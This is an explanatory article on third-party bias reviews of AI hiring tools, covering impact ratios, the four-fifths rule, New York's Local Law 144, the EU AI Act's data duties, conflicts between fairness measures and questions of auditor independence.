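# Third-party bias review of AI training data and outputs

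## What a third-party bias review is

In a third-party bias review, people who neither built nor use an AI system examine whether it treats groups of people or points of view unfairly. For example, a company that buys a tool to read CVs and score job applicants may want an outsider with no stake in the result to check the vendor's claim that the scores are fair.

Most of the public evidence about such reviews comes from hiring, where a wrong score can lose someone a job. Charlotte Burrows (2026) warned in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that automated screening can turn away qualified people for reasons that no one, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work.

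### Three meanings of "bias"

People who ask whether the CV tool "is biased" may have different worries, and it helps to separate these before looking at any data.

One worry is that the training data misrepresents a population. Suppose the vendor built the tool from ten years of CVs at firms that rarely hired women over fifty. Its scores for these women would then be based on only a few examples. Burrows writes that developers design these tools with data that does not sufficiently reflect all workers, and that the tools can then exclude qualified people on grounds such as race, sex or disability.

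Another is about results that differ between groups. For example, the tool might recommend half of the men and two-fifths of the women. Anyone with the records can find this gap by counting, but counting doesn't show whether the gap is unfair. It might come from a real requirement of the job or from a flaw in the scoring.

Another kind of bias is slant towards a point of view. A language model that summarizes each applicant might describe volunteering for one political cause warmly and for its rival coldly. A general chat system might argue one side of a tax dispute more fully than the other. Slant is harder to quantify because employers rarely record applicants' politics, and reviewers have to agree on what an even-handed answer would look like before they can measure how far an output departs from it.

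A system can have one of these faults without the others. If men hold nine in ten senior engineering jobs, an accurate sample of senior engineers will be 90% male, and a model that selects people who resemble them may well favour men even though the data is representative. Conversely, an unrepresentative sample may do no measurable harm if the feature that predicts good work, such as a welding certificate, predicts it equally well for everyone.

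### What goes in and what comes out

Ingested data means everything a system takes in. For the CV tool, that includes the old CVs in its training data and their labels, such as "hired" or "rejected", which record somebody's past judgement. It also includes any fine-tuning examples, which a developer uses to adapt an existing model to a new task, and the job description and applicant's CV that the tool reads while in use. The output is whatever the system returns, such as a score, a ranking, a decision or text.

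A reviewer who looks only at outputs may find that women pass a hiring tool's screening less often without learning why. Past recruiters may have marked women down, leaving that bias in the training labels, or the tool may penalise career breaks. These faults need different repairs. Outcome counts are even less useful for small groups. If six applicants last year had a long gap in their work history because of illness, their results will show little, but a check of the training data might quickly show that it contains no such CVs. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, cite earlier research in which an excessive focus on model outcomes kept auditors from understanding how the organisation around a system worked.

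Looking only at the data fails in a different way. Even if a vendor balances the sample and removes every mention of sex, the tool may still sort by sex through a proxy (a variable that stands in for another), such as attendance at a women's college. A postcode can similarly be a proxy for ethnicity. The employer also makes choices that aren't in the training data, such as the pass mark. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply. With a pass mark of 60, the tool passes 60 men and 54 women. With a pass mark of 80, it passes 20 men and 12 women. The women's pass rate falls from 90% of the men's to 60%, even though the model and the data are the same.

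Official advice in the United States has covered both data and outputs. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, sets out the questions auditors should ask. Several concern performance, including whether the system suits the setting where people use it. Others concern the provenance, quality, relevance and breadth of the data used in the system's training, testing and daily operation.

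### Who does the reviewing, and what they call it

In a first-party review, an organisation's own staff examine its system. In a second-party review, the reviewer has a tie to one side of the sale, as when a consultant works for the vendor or a buyer inspects its supplier. A third-party reviewer is independent of both the vendor and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system on real people).

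Third-party reviewers have less reason than insiders to flatter a system, but they also tend to have less access to it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a survey of the auditing field, lists getting full access to the system as a problem for second-party and third-party auditors but not for first-party ones. Insiders already have the relevant material, and NTIA judged in 2024 that internal evaluation was the more mature practice. It also thought self-assessment unlikely to be enough, because organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than an outsider would be.

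Sources differ on which reviews count as third-party. Kim and colleagues define third-party work as assessment by individuals external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this includes a colleague from another department, though they plainly mean to contrast it with internal work. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, an account of a 2021 proposal by the researcher Deborah Raji, classes audits by consultants as internal, along with audits by employees. Some writers reserve "third-party" for reviewers with no contract with the company, which would exclude most reviews that a company pays for. A buyer who sees the phrase in a sales brochure should therefore ask what tie the reviewer had to the vendor. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), the survey behind the Montreal summary, warns that without widely used standards, a claim that a system has been audited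 is difficult to verify, whichever party did the work, and may make harm worse.

This work goes by several overlapping names. "Evaluation" is the broadest and covers any assessment, even a brief accuracy test. An audit compares a system with a specific set of criteria and reports the findings to, for example, the company, a regulator or the public. Assurance gives others justified confidence in a system by examining both how it was made and what it does.

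In their framework for third-party assurance of AI, Kim and colleagues borrow the distinction between audit and assurance from business accounting. In accounting, an audit checks a firm's statements and records against the activities they describe. Assurance also examines the processes that produce the records, by gathering feedback from employees, observing how the organisation behaves and looking at its quality controls.

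| | Audit | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer examines | Outcomes | Outcomes and the processes behind them |
| When | Mostly after deployment | Throughout the system's life |
| Aim | Finding faults and breaches of rules | Working with the people involved to reduce risks |

For the CV tool, an audit might compute last year's pass rates by sex and ethnicity. Assurance would include that audit. The reviewer would also interview the people who chose the training data and ask who approves changes to the scoring.

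Many writers distinguish these terms differently or not at all. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) applies "audit" to assessment throughout a system's lifecycle, which is most of what Kim and colleagues call assurance. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) combines the two words in its title and reports no consensus on how to perform an audit. Speaking at an event, Miranda Bogen said in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that the day's talks had already produced two or three definitions of auditing, including checks on computer chips and checks on corporate practices. A review's title is therefore weak evidence of what the reviewer did. The description of scope and method is much better evidence, and NTIA calls its disclosure critical.

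### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Most hiring reviews report impact ratios. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the system selects or recommends. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the CV tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

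Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8, so the rule does not flag it. If the tool had selected 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the rule would have flagged it. The rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four federal bodies adopted jointly and which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations. It helps a reviewer look for adverse impact, a gap in selection rates that is large enough, and unlikely enough to be due to chance, to require justification.

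The ratio can mislead in both directions, as the agencies recognized. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of official questions and answers, gives the example of an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The hiring rates are 20% and 15%, so the ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold. But if the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black hiring rate would have been higher than the white rate. The agencies would not assume adverse impact from such numbers unless other evidence supported it, such as the same gap persisting over a longer period.

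The opposite error, missing a real disparity, can occur when nearly everyone passes. In another of the EEOC's illustrations, a bar on applicants with an arrest record excludes 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be excluded, and with nationwide figures supporting the comparison, the agencies would treat it as adverse impact.

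Sample size matters just as much for the CV tool. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap as wide as 50 against 40 in groups of 100 would occur by chance about 15 times in 100. With 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, the ratio is again 0.8, but a gap that wide would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 trials. Readers therefore need the counts as well as the ratio to judge whether chance could explain the gap.

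The four-fifths rule is a screening heuristic, not the legal test of discrimination. The EEOC wrote that it "is not intended as a legal definition". The Guidelines do not cover age or disability, so a reviewer who applies the rule to either is using it outside their scope.

The legal test for unequal effects comes from Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and has no numerical threshold. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the test's three steps. The complainant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, which means it falls more heavily on a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. The complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative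 with less impact. An employer with a ratio of 0.7 may therefore be within the law, while one with a ratio of 0.95 may be breaking it, particularly if somebody discriminated on purpose.

How much a gap should count is now disputed. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to keep their numbers balanced. It would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Burrows regards the protection against disparate impact as a foundation of civil rights law, and holds that the long-standing question of whether a test measures what the job requires still applies to a machine that scores CVs. On that view, a gap does not by itself make an employer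 liable, but the employer must then answer that question.

Official support for the rule has been draining away in the meantime:

- EEOC (2023) had explained how to assess adverse impact in AI selection tools. The agency has since taken that document off its website, as the law firm Seyfarth records in Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).
- The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations.
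- The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda, as the National Law Review describes it, projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and would leave other agencies free to go on applying them.

Anyone who cites the Guidelines in a contract or report should first check their current status. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that rescinding them would not remove employers' underlying liability. A reviewer can calculate an impact ratio whether or not the government endorses it.

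### Why organisations commission reviews, and how one runs

Organisations commission these reviews for four main reasons. The law may require one. New York City has a bias-audit law for automated hiring tools, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code and conduct* (2024) describes the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to undergo regular independent audits. Customers may demand one, as the company with the CV tool does. A company may agree to one as part of settling a discrimination claim. Or the maker may have its own doubts and want an outside opinion before a customer or a court forms one. Some reviews are not commissioned by anyone. *Can AI be Auditable?* gives the example of journalists at ProPublica, who audited an algorithm that US courts used to predict reoffending.

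Whatever prompts it, the work runs in roughly this order, though a gap in the outputs often sends the reviewer back to the data:

1. Fix the scope: which system, which uses, which groups or points of view.
2. Choose the reviewer and secure access.
3. Examine the ingested data.
4. Test the outputs.
5. Write up the findings.
6. Use them to buy the product, change it or withdraw it.

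## Deciding what the review must cover

A company that commissions a review of its CV tool must first specify what the reviewer will examine, and the law determines part of that. Of the rules a buyer of a hiring tool or chat system is most likely to face, only New York City's requires an outside reviewer.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force, enforceable since July 2023 | Required every year |
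| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Applies to hiring tools from 2 December 2027 | Optional |
| California employment regulations | In force since October 2025 | Not required, but testing can count as evidence |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI amendment | In force since January 2026 | Not required |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Not required |
| US federal memo on buying language models | In force since December 2025 | Not required |

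### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers and employment agencies to use an automated employment decision tool in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* lists the detailed rule as adopted. A state audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). But in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects DCWP to enforce the law more aggressively and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

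The law covers fewer tools than its name suggests. Under the rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, a tool counts if it uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation, and if the employer relies on that output in one of three ways: considering nothing else, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives the CV score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each. It doesn't apply to the same tool if the employer gives the score and the interview equal weight and never uses the score to overrule other conclusions. It also doesn't cover software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite, because those people haven't applied for a job.

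For a tool that selects or classifies people, the auditor must calculate each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants, then each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median. The impact ratio compares these scoring rates instead of selection rates.

An impact ratio calculated at the median can be misleading when an employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 48/52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 14 men and 6 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43.

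The auditor must produce these figures by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) uses the groups that employers must report to the EEOC, which do not include age or disability. The auditor must also state how many people the calculations omit because nobody recorded their group.

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the group's size, its selection or scoring rate and the auditor's reason for the exclusion. The threshold is a crude way to avoid unreliable figures because it depends on the group's share of the data, not the number of people in it. An auditor could exclude a group of 1,900 from a pool of 100,000 applicants, although that is plenty of people to measure, but would have to include a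 group of five in a pool of 200.

The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use, and may pool the records of several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's official FAQ, says the employers need not have used the tool for the same type of job. A bank that hires analysts could therefore rely on an audit based mostly on records of warehouse applicants, provided it also contributed its own.

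If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data but must explain why. DCWP has set no standard for significance or for test data. It forbids auditors from filling gaps in the records by inferring people's sex or ethnicity, for example from their names.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and DCWP states that the law requires no specific action in response to the results. An employer could therefore publish an impact ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might still be breaking discrimination law. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes a recent change to New York State's Human Rights Law, under which a practice with a discriminatory effect must pass a business-necessity test much like Title VII's. Someone bringing such a claim could use a low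 published ratio that the employer ignored.

The employer is responsible for having the audit done, although the vendor may arrange it. Anyone who helped use, develop or distribute the tool cannot audit it. During the audit, the auditor also cannot work for the employer or vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

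### The European Union's duties on data

Local Law 144 requires figures about a tool's outputs but does not cover its training data. By contrast, Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data used to develop "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruiting and selecting staff. It places the duties on the provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system or has it developed.

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires the provider to examine where the data came from, why any personal data was first collected, how the data were labelled and cleaned, and what they were assumed to measure. The provider must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights, and take steps to prevent them. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used, and must suit the place and setting. A vendor that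 trained its CV tool on American applications would therefore need to check whether the data suit Portugal before selling it there. Article 10 names no fairness measure or threshold, so a reviewer who follows it must choose both.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and the other uses in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a private company signs a contract in 2028 for a tool first sold in 2026, Article 10 may therefore not apply, but the company can still write the same checks into the contract.

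Under the EU AI Act, providers of hiring tools may check their own compliance. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control", with no outside body involved, for most Annex III uses, although some biometric systems do need an outside body. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the internal procedure, in which the provider verifies its own quality management and examines its own technical documents. *Recital 67*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, notes that providers can meet the data duties by using third parties that offer certified compliance services, including checks on the data sets.

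Comparing ethnic groups also requires knowing who belongs to each, and EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of that information. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use it to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved that permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. The permission already applies, but the duties in Article 10 take effect much later. It covers special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, health, religion and political opinions. Sex and age are not special categories, so a reviewer can usually study them under the ordinary data protection rules.

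The organisation may use these data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job. It must secure the data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first. It also must not let "other parties" have access to them, which is a problem for a third-party review. A cautious vendor might run the reviewer's code on its own machines and hand over only the counts. Before anyone plans the tests, a lawyer should determine whether a reviewer who works under contract inside the vendor's systems is an "other party".

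### American states and the federal government

California's employment regulations apply the state's discrimination law to automated decision systems. They don't require anti-bias testing, but they make evidence of it, or the lack of it, relevant when someone brings a claim. A court can consider how recent and thorough the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about the findings. An old or narrow test therefore gives an employer little protection, and a test that found a problem may hurt an employer that did nothing about it. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes employers' position there as increasingly complex.

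Illinois bars employers from using AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, and from using postcodes as a proxy for one. Employers must also give notice that they use AI. The law gives them a reason to test their tools, but it leaves the method to them and doesn't require them to hire anyone to do the testing.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required impact assessments for high-risk systems, but in May 2026 the governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed the Act before it took effect and replaced it with a weaker law. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists impact assessments among the duties dropped, and Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* says the remaining duties are transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. The new law's start date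 is uncertain. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says it depends on the state attorney general finishing the detailed rules in time, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) adds that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. LawFuel reports that enforcement is stayed until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, but advises companies to prepare for January.

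The federal government has moved away from measuring group outcomes. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told agencies to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible and to give its enforcement low priority. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private claimants can still rely on the disparate-impact test in Title VII, and state and city laws still apply. But an employer is now less likely to hear from a federal agency about a low impact ratio. Not measuring the ratio still seems unwise for a company that hires in New York or California.

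OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to put two principles into new contracts for language models. According to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), "truth-seeking" means that models must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into the outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The Department of Energy (2026) has since issued a letter on how its purchasing should follow the memo.

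The memo relies on contract terms and vendor disclosures, and does not require an outside review. A vendor might still want one, because intention is hard to prove and a buyer will probably look at outputs. Draft terms from the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, would let the government test models with its own benchmarks. The campaign group EPIC and its partners object that nobody has defined ideological neutrality, so officials would have wide discretion to fail a model. A reviewer who tests for slant also has no definition to work from.

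### One model or the whole decision

Even a company under the strictest of these rules has a lot left to decide. It could start with where the review begins and ends. The CV tool is probably one of several steps. A form may reject some people before the tool scores anyone, and a recruiter decides afterwards whom to call.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply. The form turns away anyone with a career break of more than a year, which removes 20 men and 80 women. The tool then recommends half of the remaining applicants, 90 men and 60 women. A review of the tool alone would find identical selection rates. Over the whole process, 45% of the men and 30% of the women are recommended, an impact ratio of 0.67. New York's rule defines the selection rate as a share of everyone who applied. Applying that definition literally would expose the gap, but only if the auditor's data includes the people the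 form rejected.

A vendor that sells to hundreds of employers can reasonably commission a review of the model alone, because it doesn't control the rest of the hiring process. An employer that deploys the model needs a review of the whole process, since that is what its applicants go through. It should also ask for figures at each step, or it won't know which step to fix.

### One job or all jobs together

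Pooling jobs gives a larger sample, but gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. For the engineering job, the tool selects 50 men and 30 women. For the office job, it selects 30 men and 50 women. In total it selects 80 men and 80 women, so the pooled impact ratio is 1, even though the ratio within each job is 0.6. Researchers have found real hiring systems with gaps of this kind that did not show in the totals.

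Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any single job. If women apply mostly for the job with the fewest openings per applicant, they will have a lower overall selection rate even if the tool treats men and women alike in every job.

Splitting the data by job can leave too few applicants to learn much from. A company that fills forty kinds of job may have only a dozen applicants for some of them. A sensible compromise is to group jobs that use the same version of the tool and similar criteria, then report results for each group with enough applicants to measure, along with the total. Someone has to set the groups before looking at the results, because regrouping jobs afterwards is an easy way to hide a gap.

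### Which groups and which harm

Broad groups can hide gaps in the same way as jobs. Suppose the tool selects 60 of 100 white men, 40 of 100 white women, 40 of 100 Black men and 60 of 100 Black women. It selects half of the applicants of each sex and each race. White women and Black men do worse, but this is visible only when the review looks at race and sex together.

But the number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes and seven ethnic categories give 14 combinations, or about 71 people each if 1,000 applicants divide evenly. Adding four age bands and disability status gives 112 combinations, with about nine people in each. A reviewer can't test all of these from records alone. It makes sense to choose the ones that local law protects and any others that there is a specific reason to worry about. If the tool penalises gaps in employment, for example, mothers and people with a history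 of illness deserve attention even where no rule lists them. If the employer never recorded a characteristic, the reviewer will need made-up applications or a study of the data instead.

The commissioner also has to name the harm. In hiring, the harm is usually being rejected, but in a system that flags benefit claims for fraud investigation, it is being selected. If such a system flags 10% of one group and 5% of another, an impact ratio calculated as it is for hiring gives 0.5 for the group flagged less often, even though that group is better off. For a tool that writes summaries of applicants, the harm may be a colder or vaguer description, which might not show up in an employer's records of who advanced.

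### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose the reviewer compares two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 are qualified for the job, and in group B, 20 are. The tool selects 80% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified people selected | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Unqualified people selected | 5 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
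| Total selected | 45 | 24 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The tool is fair by one measure, because qualified people have the same chance of being selected in both groups, and the same is true of unqualified people. But the impact ratio is 24/45, or 0.53, far below four-fifths. Among the selected candidates, one in nine from group A is unqualified, compared with one in three from group B.

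When two groups differ in the share of people who are qualified, a tool with equal error rates for both groups must select them at different rates, whatever its design. The only exception is a tool that picks qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which doesn't help the employer find qualified people. The share of selected people who are qualified will also differ between the groups, unless the tool never selects an unqualified person. For example, if a tool selects 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people, and a share *p* of a group is qualified, it selects 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) of the group. That is 45% when *p* is 0.5 and 24% when *p* is 0.2. The share of selected people who are qualified is 0.8*p* divided by that selection rate, so it also falls as *p* falls.

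Improving the tool's result on one measure worsens its result on another. To reach an impact ratio of 0.8 without changing group A's selections, the tool must select 36 people from group B, which is 12 more. Only four qualified people in group B remain unselected, so at least eight of the 12 will be unqualified. The tool could instead cut the number selected from group A from 45 to 30. Only five of those 45 are unqualified, so at least ten of the 15 it drops will be qualified. The employer might instead want selected candidates from either group to be equally likely to be qualified. The tool could select 16 qualified and two unqualified people from group B, so that 89% of those selected are qualified, as in group A. An unqualified person would then have a 10% chance of selection in group A and a 2.5% chance in group B.

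The best-known public dispute about algorithmic bias involved this conflict. ProPublica's journalists found that an algorithm courts used to predict reoffending wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both statements could be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

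Which measure deserves most weight depends partly on how far the label "qualified" can be trusted. Comparing error rates makes sense if "qualified" means holding a licence that the job legally requires. But if it means that past managers rated similar people highly, the figures of 50 and 20 may themselves reflect bias, and a tool with equal error rates would reproduce it. The impact ratio has the advantage of not depending on such labels, but it doesn't show whether a requirement is fair. One commenter on New York's draft rule, in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, complained that fairness "cannot be boiled down to a simple impact ratio" and that auditors must also consider whether the scores are valid.

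Error rates are also hard to measure in practice. To calculate how many qualified people a tool rejects, the reviewer must know which rejected people were qualified, and employers seldom learn that about people they never hired. The reviewer may have to ask for a separate skills test, or for experienced recruiters to judge a sample of rejected CVs without seeing the tool's scores.

### Who should choose the measure, and when

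The deployer should normally choose the measure, because it makes the decisions about real people and is legally responsible for those decisions. It should take legal advice and hear from people whom the tool will score, such as staff representatives or a disability group. The vendor shouldn't choose alone, since it has an interest in the measure that makes its product look best. The reviewer is a poor choice too. A statistician can explain what each measure implies, but deciding whether to reject a larger number of qualified people from group A or select a larger number of unqualified people from group B is a judgement about who should bear the harm from errors. The reviewer should be free to report other measures, particularly if the deployer's choice leaves out an obvious harm.

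They should settle this before anyone sees results. In the example above, a vendor could truthfully advertise equal error rates while a critic truthfully announced a ratio of 0.53, and either could have picked the measure after seeing the results. Running more comparisons also makes a false alarm more likely. If a tool treats everyone alike and a reviewer runs 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. Someone could then report only the false alarms or only the clean comparisons, depending on the result they wanted.

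A plan made in advance can't foresee everything, and a reviewer who stumbles on a serious problem outside it should report that problem and make clear that it came from an unplanned check. For the CV tool, the deployer and reviewer might sign and date a plan like this before the vendor releases any data:

- **Decision:** everything from the application form to the invitation to interview, with separate figures for the form, the tool's score and the recruiter's choice.
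- **Jobs:** each group of similar jobs with at least 500 applicants in the past year, then all jobs together.
- **Groups:** sex, ethnicity, combinations of the two, and people over and under 40. Disability gets a separate test, because few applicants disclose it.
- **Main measure:** the impact ratio for invitations to interview, with the counts behind it.
- **Second measure:** the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects, based on a skills test that a random sample of all applicants takes.
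- **Response:** if a ratio is below 0.8, or a gap is too large to put down to chance, the reviewer traces it to a step in the process and the deployer must justify that step or change it.

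## Choosing the reviewer and securing access

The plan for the CV tool needs a reviewer who can carry it out, and no licence shows who can. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 people in New York's bias-audit market, found that "auditors" there did four different jobs: preparing a client's data for an audit, calculating the ratios and writing the report, advising on how to reduce a gap, and certifying that somebody else had done the audit properly. A company that asks for quotes should say which job it wants.

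### Who does this work

| Reviewer | Good at | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist audit firm | Running the same tests on many tools | May depend on repeat business from a few vendors |
| Employment-testing consultancy | Judging whether a score measures what the job requires | May know less about how models learn from data |
| Accounting firm | Checking records and controls under established independence rules | May need outside help with the model |
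| Law firm | Explaining what a finding would mean in court | May need outside statisticians |
| University team | Devising new tests and publishing them | May work too slowly for a purchase |
| Government measurement laboratory | Developing test methods that others can repeat | Unlikely to take on one employer's tool |
| Court-appointed monitor | Getting access, because a judge can order it | Exists only after a legal case, and the order limits the scope |
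| Campaign group | Hearing from the people a system affects | Seldom gets inside access, and has a cause to advance |
| Journalists | Choosing their own targets and publishing freely | Seldom get inside access |

Reviewing the CV tool requires expertise in statistics, employment testing and discrimination law, and few small firms have all three. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that, in audits of the most advanced AI developers, a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole result. The same arrangement would suit a review of a hiring tool, because otherwise the statistician and the lawyer may each assume that the other has checked the applicant records.

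Prices are hard to compare because most contracts are confidential. A buyer can ask every bidder to price the same written plan and separately list the time they allow for obtaining data. *Auditing Work* found that disputes with vendors over data made audits take longer.

### Independence is several questions

A reviewer can meet New York's ban on financial interests and still have good reasons to please the client.

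The company under review usually pays the reviewer's fee. If the fee is due whatever the result, the reviewer has less direct incentive to report a favourable finding, but may still expect one to bring more work. In other fields, according to Brundage and colleagues, a client typically counts as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A young audit firm with five clients paying equal fees would exceed either threshold with every client, since each would supply 20%.

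Whoever sets the scope of a review can get a clean result from an honest reviewer by leaving out the places where bias might be found. A vendor might ask the reviewer to test for bias by sex but not ethnicity, or to test the scoring model but not the form used to screen out applicants before scoring. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and to widen the inquiry when they find signs of a problem. In a hiring review, the deployer should still choose the main measure, but the reviewer should be free to add others.

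If a vendor that commissions a review can veto its publication, buyers will see the good reviews and never learn about the others. Some contracts for outside assessments of AI even keep the assessor's name from the public. A vendor can fairly ask to correct factual errors and protect trade secrets, and a fixed comment period can allow for both. The reviewer can publish any remaining objections alongside the findings.

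Selling other services to the client is more contentious. One auditor in *Auditing Work* needed to work closely with clients on their data practices to audit them well. Two other interviewees thought an auditor should give no advice, and did not call themselves auditors because they sold advice, which they said paid better. Poor records make a poor audit, but a firm that designed last year's fix has an interest in finding that it worked. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) notes that the EU's Digital Services Act covers what an auditor sold to the platform in the 12 months before the audit. A buyer could use the same period, or hire one firm to prepare the data and another to test it.

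Finally, the reviewer may rely on the client's data and tools. An interviewee in *Auditing Work* said an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". A vendor that prepares the data extract for the review could do the same without the reviewer knowing. Another interviewee described a client that had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male. The reviewer should compare the number of applicants in the extract with the employer's own recruitment records, and recalculate the ratios instead of copying them from the vendor's dashboard.

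### A way to grade independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (September 2026) proposed giving an auditor three grades for independence instead of a yes-or-no answer. The "party" grade depends on who controls and pays the auditor. The "substrate" grade falls as the auditor's AI shares more of its technical parts, such as its underlying model, software tools and hosting, with the system under audit. The "evidence" grade depends on who could have altered the records.

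| Grade | Party | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model and tools | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness, so later changes show |
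| 3 | An auditor whom a regulator or insurer appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat, with an independent route to the data | Records from a secured environment that proves which code produced them |

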